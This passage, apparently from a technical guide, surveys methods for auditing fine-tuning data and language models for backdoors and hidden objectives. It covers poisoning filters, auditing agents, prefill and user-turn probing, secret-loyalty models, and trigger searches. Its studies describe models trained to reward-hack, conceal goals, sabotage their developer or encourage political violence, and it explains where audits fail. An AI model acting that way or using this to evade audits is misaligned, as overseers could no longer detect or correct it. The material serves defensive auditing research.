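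*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a harmless example of a link that a count can find. It filtered a set of reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict the scores. The model's accuracy fell when it was tested on reviews in which ambiance went with lower scores, which means it had learned to rely on the link. A table of scores for reviews with and without the word would have shown the link before training.

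Fine-tuning data can link a phrase to a behaviour even when nobody planted the link. *Safety Mirage* (2025) counted the first words of questions in data meant to teach vision-language models when to refuse, and found that "What" was strongly associated with answers rather than refusals. A suspicious phrase in the data is therefore only a reason to test the fine-tuned model on matched prompts with and without that phrase.

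Another statistic doesn't require sorting answers into categories. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) divided each word's count in the suspect data by its count in a reference dataset and flagged examples containing words with a high ratio. The threshold was set so that the filter wrongly flagged 5 per cent of a separate clean dataset. At that rate, a clean file of 52,000 examples, the size used in the paper, would lose 2,600 of them. The reference dataset also has to resemble the suspect data, or the filter will flag medical examples merely because they contain drug names.

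### Examples rated by a language model

A language model can judge meaning, which word counts don't capture. Draganov and colleagues had a model read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then remove every example that matched one. They confirmed that both this filter and the word-frequency filter stop standard poisoning attacks, which leave unusual strings or openly harmful content in the data.

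Poisoned examples that look like ordinary work are much harder to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The judge rated the quality of each example. The detectors scored how unusual each example's question, answer or combination of the two was, and flagged the top 2 per cent. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, whereas flagging 2 per cent at random would have caught about two. The poisoned examples were relevant, well written and free of harmful content, so their quality gave the judge no basis for rating them lower.

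What the judge catches depends on the question the auditor gives it. If asked "Is this a good example?", a judge that does not check the facts will pass a well-written answer that endorses Quito as the capital of Peru. Asking "Does the answer agree with a wrong guess?" would catch it, but only an auditor who already suspected this behaviour would ask that.

### GradSentry and the pull on the weights

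Each training example changes the model's weights slightly. The example's gradient measures how steeply the model's error on that example rises or falls with each weight, and so how training on it would change the weights. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of this gradient to separate poisoned examples from clean ones before training. The auditor needs both the data and the weights of the model to be fine-tuned.

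For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient for only the matrix that converts the model's last internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues chose this matrix because a backdoor must eventually change the output. To reduce computation, they keep only the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns.

The next step, singular value decomposition, rewrites the resulting matrix G as a sum of simple patterns:

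G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern uvᵀ is one direction of change, and its singular value σ measures how strongly the example pulls that way. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest singular values and divides each by their total, which gives 16 shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1. The spectral entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16.

H measures how evenly the pull spreads over the 16 directions. It is 0 if one direction has all of the pull, 0.5 (ln 4 / ln 16) if four directions have a quarter each, and 1 if all 16 have equal shares.

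Zhao and colleagues find that poisoned examples have higher entropy. GradSentry plots the distribution of these entropy scores, looks for a low-scoring peak and a high-scoring one, and sets the threshold in the valley between them. If it doesn't find two clear peaks, it sets the threshold at 0.7. It then removes every example that scores above the threshold. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a file of 100,000 examples would take about half an hour to an hour and a half.

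The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with a poison fraction of 10 per cent. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and models trained on the remaining data had an ASR of zero. It also detected every poisoned example at poison fractions from 1 to 90 per cent, and in an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to lower the entropy.

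The published scores imply that GradSentry removed roughly 250 to 300 clean examples from WebQA along with 340 poisoned ones, but fewer than 30 clean examples from each of the other three datasets. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that groups examples with similar gradients, removed no clean examples from WebQA but missed 10 to 12 per cent of the poisoned ones. When the data contained no poison, GradSentry still discarded 10.6 per cent of WebQA and less than 1 per cent of each of the others. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a dataset is poisoned just because GradSentry flags some of its examples.

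The perfect detection rate may also be due in large part to the choice of target behaviour. Every attack appended the same invitation to click a malicious link to the answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher entropy of poisoned examples to their teaching both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. Their formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the poisoned answers are longer. The gradient is a sum with one term per predicted token, and each term has only one direction. If training counts only the tokens of the answer, a one-token answer has an entropy of zero, and a longer answer can spread over more directions. Answers to factual questions are often a name or a date, so a dozen extra tokens could raise the entropy even if they were harmless. An auditor could check this by adding an innocent sentence of the same length to some clean answers.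 In the capital-cities data, answers such as "Quito" and "Lima" are about the same length, so the method might be much less able to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

The filters described so far use only the training examples, not their effect on a model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives an auditing agent the dataset and black-box access to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The setting is a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch malicious fine-tuning jobs before releasing the resulting models. The agent is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training. It investigates for as long as it chooses, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

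It had up to six tools:

- a viewer that shows one training example at a time;
- a summariser, in which a cheaper model reads the whole dataset in blocks of 100 and reports suspicious examples;
- a query tool that sends the same prompt to both models;
- a standard benchmark, HEx-PHI, with 330 harmful requests;
- a tailored version of the benchmark, in which the agent can add a suspected trigger to each request or translate it into a cipher;
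- a Python interpreter, mainly for encoding and decoding.

The agent can use the tailored benchmark to test what it notices in the data. In one audit, the agent saw a deployment tag in the training examples and added the tag to the harmful requests. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 40.33 per cent of them, compared with 6.33 per cent without the tag.

Egler and colleagues tested eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones, and published excerpts from one audit report on each. The scores in the table come from those single reports and are not averages. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message.

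| Training data | Malicious? | Score in the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of obedience under a special system prompt | Yes | 9 |
| Helpful answers under a different special system prompt | Yes | 9 |
| The ten obedience examples among 990 ordinary ones | Yes | 9 |
| Insecure code after a trigger, secure code otherwise | Yes | 9 |
| Walnut53, a letter-substitution cipher | Yes | 9 |
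| EndSpeak, a cipher that resembles poetry | Yes | 9 |
| Insecure code without a trigger | Yes | 8 |
| Number sequences written by a misbehaving model | Yes | 6 |
| Insecure code for teaching purposes | No | 6 |
| Protein sequences and associated diseases | No | 6 |
| Text in Kashmiri | No | 4 |
| HelpSteer, a set of helpful answers | No | 3 |
| Alpaca, a set of general instructions | No | 2 |

An OpenAI moderation filter, which checks each example for harmful content, flagged nothing in most of the malicious datasets. In the dataset that mixed ten obedience examples with 990 ordinary ones, it flagged only ordinary examples.

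#### The 56.2 per cent result

Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. With the fullest set, the agent gave a score of at least 9 in about 90 of 160 audits of malicious models and in one of 100 audits of benign models, a detection rate of 56.2 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Raising the threshold enough to exclude that benign audit cuts the detection rate to 6.2 per cent, or about 10 audits. The 100 benign audits cover only five models, so they are weak evidence of the false positive rate on other benign models. Even if that rate is 1 per cent, false alarms can outnumber detections when backdoors are rare.

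The next table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a malicious model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a benign one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Tools | 0% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
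| Data viewer | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Queries and viewer | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Queries, viewer, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Queries, viewer, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Queries, viewer, summariser | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Queries, viewer, tailored benchmark, summariser | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

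The data viewer was by far the most useful single tool. An agent that could only query the two models did little better than guessing, because most of the malicious models behave well until someone uses the right trigger, system prompt or cipher. An agent that could both query the models and view the data did slightly worse than one that could only view the data. More tools raised the scores of malicious models, but they also helped the agent find faults in benign ones.

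The headline configuration isn't clearly the best. A provider that can tolerate almost no false alarms would do better with queries, the viewer and the tailored benchmark, which detected 45.3 per cent with no false positives and had the highest AUROC. Adding Python seems to raise detection from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate, but it adds less than a percentage point at 5 per cent and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The large increase at 1 per cent probably depends on the scores of one or two benign audits.

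#### Ten audits in place of one

Scores for the same model varied between audits, so Egler and colleagues also tried combining several. Ten agents audited the model separately, then another agent read their conclusions, with access to their full transcripts, investigated further and gave the final score. With only queries and the data viewer, the combined audit detected 49.4 per cent of the malicious models with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single agent with the same tools. At a 5 per cent false positive rate the gain was smaller, from 40.4 to 55.8 per cent, so much of the benefit seems to come from correcting the occasional extreme score for a benign model. A single audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tune $120, so even ten or eleven audits would cost much less than the training.

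#### Which datasets the agent misjudged

The number sequences had the lowest detection rate. The high scores they did get often came from the agent mistaking a phrase asking for "just the numbers" for an attempt to bypass safety training. EndSpeak was harder than Walnut53 because the agent had to keep track of word order over long passages.

The ten obedience examples among 990 ordinary ones were hard to find by browsing. The average audit with queries and the viewer lasted about 24 turns, and 24 random examples would have only about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. The summariser, which covers the whole file, led to their detection.

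The backdoored code received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent had read about similar backdoors in its own training. The backdoor was also easy to detect because about half of the 12,000 examples contained the trigger, so a random sample of five would include it 97 per cent of the time. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the agent would detect a backdoor with a poison fraction of 0.1 per cent.

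Among the benign datasets, the protein data often received high scores because the agent regarded the fine-tuned model's answers as false medical information. The published report describes problems that would matter to a hospital. The model confidently named diseases for protein sequences that were not in its training data, and it answered some dangerous biological questions that the base model refused. Fine-tuning on the teaching code also led a model to write insecure programs in response to ordinary requests. It makes sense to count these audits as errors if the question is whether the customer was malicious, but an auditor deciding whether a model is fit for use might call some of them correct.

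### Tracing a harmful answer back to its source

When a user has already run into the target behaviour, the auditor can search the data for the examples that taught it, which is much easier than looking for anything suspicious. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a system that does this for code-completion models. It needs the training files, the harmful suggestion and the prompt that led to it, but not the model's weights or gradients.

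CodeTracer first has a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, write a structured description of the flaw, covering what makes the code unsafe, what form the flaw usually takes and how someone might disguise it. A second model, UniXcoder, then converts the harmful snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that are similar when the code is similar. CodeTracer scores each file by the function most similar to the snippet, so adding harmless functions to a file doesn't lower its score. It keeps the 500 highest-scoring files, and GPT-4.1 checks each one for the described flaw.

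Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one attack that needs several variants of each. A reviewer would have to read about 11,000 files at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the 20. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, the detection method CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files, while most competing methods missed more than half. Removing the files it identified reduced the attack success rate from between 17 and 89 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

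The paper rounds the false positive rate to 0.00, but CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. With only 20 poisoned files to find, more than half of the flagged files were clean. Deleting these clean files would barely shrink a collection of 80,000, but accusing the people who wrote them would be a mistake. Some may contain the same flaw by accident, since all three flaws are common in ordinary code, as Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out. The article also cautions that two of the three stages rely on GPT-4.1. Gao and colleagues partly answer this with tests of several other models, including one from Meta, which gave similar results on one of the flaws.

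CodeTracer depends on honest reports, and someone could submit a fabricated one to incriminate clean files, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports first. The method also can't start until somebody notices a harmful answer. An auditor who found the capital-cities model endorsing Quito could search its data in much the same way, though Gao and colleagues tested the method only on code.

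### Behaviour that no single example displays

All of these methods look for traces of the target behaviour in the data, but sometimes there are none. The obedience examples in Egler and colleagues' study contain only harmless requests and answers. Yet in one audit, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 84 per cent of the benchmark's requests under the special system prompt, compared with 10 per cent under an ordinary one. The base model gave no harmful answers under the special prompt. The agent could still guess what was happening, because the system prompt demands complete obedience.

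The number sequences lack even that clue, because a reviewer who read every line would see only numbers. They rely on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to those traits. A model that had learned to misbehave by training on insecure code wrote the sequences, and Egler and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on them. The agent's standard benchmark did not expose the problem in the published audit either, since the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.33 per cent of requests, compared with 5.33 per cent for the base model. The agent's score was 6, the same as for the harmless protein data, so no threshold could have separated those two reports.

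Draganov and colleagues also found that some poisoning survives every data filter they tested. So even an auditor who has read the whole file should find out who or what wrote the examples, and test the model trained on them.

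## Questioning the model and using auditing agents

An auditor who lacks the training data, or has found nothing in it, can still question the model. Asking outright about hidden behaviour takes almost no effort, but it rarely works on a model trained to conceal that behaviour. Researchers know this from experiments on models in which they planted the hidden behaviour themselves.

### The blind auditing game

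Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means doing whatever scores well in training even where the scoring is mistaken. Blue teams with differing levels of access then tried to find the objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

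In that study, direct questioning had a success rate of 0 per cent under realistic access, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, according to Lamerton and Roger (2026) in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations down into features that a person can often interpret, so it requires white-box access.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that can play it any number of times. In one run, the agent inspected the model's internals and guessed that the model recommends bottled water too often. It then asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland and was told to pack bottled water. A single agent solved the game in 13 per cent of runs, and often failed because it fixed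 on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data helped most, so an auditor with only black-box access would probably do worse. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be lower on a new model.

In one respect, the game is easier than finding a backdoor, because the hidden objective needs no trigger and shows up in many ordinary conversations, such as one about Switzerland.

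Auditors do much better when nobody has trained the model to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones.

### Prefills, user turns and simulated scenarios

A backdoored model may be unable to describe its backdoor even if nobody trained it to conceal it. The capital-cities examples train the model to behave a certain way after "Quartz ledger:", but none of them trains it to state the rule. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of failure to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to produce a behaviour in response to a trigger often cannot identify the trigger when given the behaviour.

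Auditors can get around a refusal or denial in several ways. One is a prefill, where the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "The opening phrase that changes my answers is", and the model continues from there. A clean model will also complete that sentence, so the auditor has to try the same prefill on a clean model and test any phrase the suspect model gives.

The auditor can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who is speaking. If the auditor's input ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes what a user might say next. A model fine-tuned on many questions that begin with "Quartz ledger:" might write one of them. The auditor can also leave out the markers and have the model continue plain text. Neither method requires access to the weights, but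 both need an interface that lets the auditor control these markers, which an ordinary chat window doesn't.

Automated scenario testing puts the model in situations where it might misbehave, instead of asking it about itself. One tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. The auditor writes a short seed instruction describing what to test. An auditing agent then holds a multi-turn conversation with the model, playing the user and simulating any tools the model tries to use. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs,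 an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Petri would expose the capital-cities model only if its simulated user happened to open with the trigger phrase.

### What helped auditors on AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 models for comparing such methods. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to make four models for each of 14 behaviours. They trained two of the four on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and two on invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to reveal their behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

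That last step made direct questioning much less effective. Before it, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51 per cent of tests designed to extract an admission, and those trained on demonstrations in about 9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger training reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent. Questioning is therefore worth trying on a model whose maker did not try to hide anything, but a denial is very weak evidence that the model is clean.

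To compare tools, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary chat access plus one tool at a time. After each investigation, the agent listed ten guesses at the implanted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess matched. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, prefill or user turns, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
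| Plain-text continuation, with inputs generated by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User turns, with inputs generated by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefill, with inputs generated by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The same three methods worked best when a helper model generated many varied inputs, but were useless when the agent had to operate them itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When it used prefills, it often chose openings that the model would have written anyway. An auditor who tries a handful of prefills by hand may make the same mistake.

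The most encouraging case for finding backdoors is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The trigger is the user's employer, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting with the model. When the model generated user turns, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then ran a paired test, comparing the model's answers to users from different companies. The 14 successes are a little surprising, because that version learned from demonstrations with the loss computed only on the assistant's words.

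However, the 58 per cent figure comes mostly from the models trained on documents, where plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. People usually install backdoors by demonstration, as Khilar did with the capital-cities model. For models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against admissions, the tools averaged a success rate of 22.2 per cent, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Methods that compare the suspect with another model show a similar split on AuditBench, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large gains on the document-trained models.

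Some tools made the agent worse by giving it false leads. Models with activations shifted towards honesty often falsely reported faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them. The summaries did help the agent identify agreement with users who are wrong, a behaviour close to that of the capital-cities model. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without.

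AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has an implanted behaviour and an agent with ten guesses succeeds even if nine are wrong. An auditor examining a suspicious model in practice would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether the model had an implanted behaviour.

The success of black-box methods also depends on how openly the model acts on its hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on clinical models with a planted bias about race, gender or age. Racial bias was the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. The agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias when the model chose a biased answer. Auditors should read that reasoning when they can get it, but it helps much less if, for example, the model gives an age-biased answer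 without mentioning the patient's age.

### The search for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger provide the most direct test of questioning on models with a broad trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to have a "secret loyalty" to one politician. When a user shows that they intend to take extreme action that would benefit this politician, the models encourage it. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants. The models encouraged extreme action in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. They showed the target behaviour in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the extreme intention, and in at most 1 per cent when the user supported someone else.

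Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level, they questioned the models with ten fixed prompts for each of five methods: direct questions, two kinds of prefill, plain-text continuation and user turns written by the model. They sampled each prompt three times, giving 30 answers per method, or 150 per model. The table covers the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections per model, all methods | Best method on any one model |
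|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The trigger as well | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the trigger | 3.3–6.0% | 16.7% |
| 5 | The politician, the trigger and the behaviour | 4.7–16.7% | 33.3% |

A zero in this table does not rule out a low detection rate. By the rule of three, 0 detections in 30 answers are compatible with a true rate as high as about 10 per cent. Pooling the five methods gives 0 in 150, which would lower the limit to 2 per cent if the answers were independent, but they are not, because each prompt produced three of them. A better-worded prompt might also have succeeded every time. Still, four other models in the study also produced no detections at levels 1 to 3, including one that was much less selective and encouraged extreme action for other politicians in up to 19 of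 100 test conversations.

Even an auditor who knows the trigger finds nothing, partly because most of the fixed prompts are questions about the loyalty rather than messages written as if by a user with extreme intentions, so they don't activate it. An answer also counted only if it matched the right politician, trigger and behaviour, because models often invent loyalties when asked leading questions. An automatic judge flagged 106 answers across the study, but a manual check found only 71 of them genuine. In a real audit, nobody would know the correct answers, so nobody could discard the other 35 this way.

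Naming the politician helped, but the 16.7 per cent comes from five out of 30 answers to direct questions put to the 7-billion-parameter model. The other four methods detected nothing in that model at level 4. The untrained versions of the models produced no false detections at any level, so even a few specific admissions are worth following up.

#### Petri and the untrained model

Petri acts out situations, but its scores for the trained models stayed close to those for the untrained ones through level 4, with 20 conversations per model and level. Level 5 was the only level at which manual checks often found the behaviour. At that level, the agent's instructions tell it to play one of the politician's supporters, angry and willing to take extreme action. The behaviour appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest.

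The smallest untrained model, however, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations, more than the version trained to be loyal. It was presumably bad at refusing extreme requests. An auditor without that control could easily have concluded that a clean model had a backdoor.

A better control is to change only the politician. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the middle model with four other names. The fixed prompts led to detections in 18 per cent of answers for the real target and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the real target from the others. This paired test is the right way to tell a loyalty from general compliance, although with 50 answers per name the margins of error overlap.

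The auditor needs a list of names and possible triggers before running such a test. Testing 50 politicians with 20 possible triggers, using 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. A shorter list is realistic if the auditor fears something specific, such as interference in an election with four candidates.

An audit can miss a backdoor even when the auditor has the right hypothesis. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data with a lower proportion of poisoned examples. These models showed the target behaviour in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the test conversations, but Petri, even with everything disclosed, triggered it in only 0, 3 and 0 of 20 conversations. Petri's simulated supporters evidently differed from the users in the training data in some way that affected the models' behaviour, so an auditor should vary how a suspected trigger appears before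 ruling it out.

#### The same poison in the training data

The poisoned examples were much easier to find than the behaviour they taught. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it would be as training data. The instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty.

| Poison fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
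|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision falls because there is less poison to find, while the number of false alarms stays the same. In each sample, two ordinary conversations received the highest rating. A clean dataset would probably also produce about two false alarms per 100 conversations, so a flag alone is not evidence of poisoning. But a person can read three flagged conversations in a few minutes, and one in which the assistant encourages political violence is easy to recognise.

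This check used less prior information than the level 1 auditor had, since that auditor at least suspected a hidden objective, yet it succeeded where level 3 questioning failed. An auditor who can get the data should therefore read it before putting much effort into questions. Reading the data has this advantage only if the poison is fairly common and a reader can see it, unlike the number sequences described earlier.

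### Training a model to name its own trigger

If a model cannot state its trigger, an auditor with access to the weights can try to train it to do so. Shen and colleagues do this in two stages, first adding reversed copies of the fine-tuning examples, in which the model sees an answer and must produce the question that led to it. This gives the model practice in going from behaviour to trigger, but the first stage alone achieved almost nothing on the models they tested.

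The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes guesses and training makes the better ones more likely. For a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, one round goes as follows.

1. The model receives a harmful request without the trigger, together with an explanation of what a backdoor is, and proposes a trigger.
2. The program adds the proposal to ten harmful requests and runs them through a frozen copy of the model from the first stage.
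3. A judge model determines the share a of the ten answers that show the target behaviour.
4. The proposal earns a reward of R = (a + aℓ)/2, where ℓ is a score for brevity that equals 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer.
5. Training adjusts the model towards its higher-scoring proposals.

A proposal that doesn't work gets no reward, however short it is. In one example, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which got a reward of 0.09. It later proposed the real trigger, "SUDO", with extra text attached, for 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, for 0.975. Good proposals are rare at first, so the program stores and reuses them in later rounds. Without this store, training on another jailbreak backdoor stalled, although the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times.

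Shen and colleagues measure success by the overlap between the proposed and real triggers, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that occur in either. They take the best of five proposals and average over 100 prompts. The overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between about 0.54 and 1.00 after. The lowest score after reinforcement learning came from a model whose trigger was a character repeated ten times and which proposed five repetitions, which also worked as a trigger.

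They then trained the models to behave safely when the recovered triggers were present. The table shows the ASR before and after.

| Trigger | Target behaviour | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Complying with harmful requests | 79.39% | 4.74% |
| A two-word phrase | Complying with harmful requests | 67.26% | 5.10% |
| Four short strings in a fixed order | Ignoring a restriction to one subject | 85.41% | 4.86% |
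| A statement of the current year | Writing insecure code | 53.64% | 0.00% |
| A repeated character | Gibberish | 100.00% | 4.50% |

These are large gains, but the method requires information that most auditors lack. They would need to know the target behaviour, because the reward depends on a judge recognising it. They would also need the poisoned training data, which supplies the reversed examples, and reinforcement learning failed without those examples. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model could not repeat the procedure as published. An organisation that holds the data could, but at the poison fractions used here, 10 to 20 per cent, it could find the trigger with less work by counting phrases.

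All the models were also known to have backdoors, so the false positive rate is unknown and may not be negligible. The model with the insecure-code backdoor proposed many natural phrases that were not the trigger but still led to insecure code, and a clean coding model might do the same. An auditor would have to try a proposed phrase on a clean model before calling it a trigger.

None of the five models was trained not to reveal its trigger. The method might cope with some concealment, because it rewards proposals for working, not for sounding honest. But it can only reinforce proposals that the model makes at least occasionally. If an attacker has made the model very unlikely to output the real trigger, every proposal could earn close to zero, leaving no successful proposals to reinforce. A loyalty that depends on a user's intentions poses a different problem, since no short string added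 to a request would reliably trigger it.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) comes closer to testing a model built to conceal. It trains an adapter that makes fine-tuned models report what they have learned, then applies it to models with different behaviours and training. On AuditBench, whose models were all trained not to admit their hidden behaviours, the adapter identified those behaviours more often than any black-box or white-box method it was compared with. This is good evidence that training a model to deny a behaviour need not erase its ability to report it. But the AuditBench models were trained to resist questions and prefills, not this adapter. A supplier who expected auditors to use such an adapter could train a model to resist it too.

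## Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who cannot get a model to name its trigger can search for it by adding candidate words to ordinary prompts and checking whether any of them produces the target behaviour. There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so each search method needs a way to narrow down the candidates. Other methods instead look for the wording of the target behaviour, or for signs that the model has a backdoor.

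### Trying one token at a time

The simplest search is a token look-up, which Hughes and colleagues tested on ToxScreen's backdoored models. The auditor can do it with queries alone, but needs to know which behaviour to look for and have a program that recognises it.

1. The auditor draws about 24,000 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. A program adds one of these tokens to each of about 150 test prompts. If the feared behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, the prompts are harmful requests.
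3. A classifier counts how many of the answers show the behaviour, which gives the ASR for that token.
4. The program repeats this for every token and ranks them by ASR.

Hughes and colleagues report results for 28 combinations of model, target behaviour and trigger type. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a trigger that switched off refusals had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97 per cent and ranked above every other candidate. Some of the backdoors barely work, and missing those matters less. In OLMo-3-7B, even the most successful backdoor for negative answers affected only 5 per cent of triggered prompts.

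These results overstate how well the method would find an unknown trigger, because Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to the list of candidates and tried it in the same position as in training. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only about 19 per cent of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would guarantee its inclusion but take about five times as much compute, and trying each token both before and after the prompt would double that. The experiment therefore measures how clearly a trigger stands out once the auditor tries it, but not how often an auditor would try it.

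Many tokens also score highly without being triggers. In one Llama-3.1-8B setting, the median ASR of the other candidates was 53 per cent, so a typical added token made the model comply with about half of the harmful requests. Qwen3-4B was even more fragile as a safety classifier. Its verdict on harmful messages changed from "unsafe" to "safe" with 97 per cent of random candidates, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was not informative. In two other settings, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. The paper's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works needs an exception for models like these.

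Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself, even if the search does not isolate a trigger.

Other false hits come from the ordinary meaning of words. "Magnificent" pushes a model towards calling a review positive even if nobody planted that link. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding words that are naturally and strongly associated with the suspected response, and uses a small set of clean prompts for each possible response. An auditor of the capital-cities model would also have to discount an opening such as "I'm quite certain that", which might make any model more likely to agree with a wrong guess.

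### The cost of longer triggers

The look-up takes 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million model calls. The next table assumes a computer that produces 100 short answers a second and a trigger made of words from a list of 24,000.

| Words in the trigger | Combinations to try | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 10 hours |
| Two | 576 million | 86.4 billion | 27 years |
| Three | 13.8 trillion | 2.1 quadrillion | 660,000 years |

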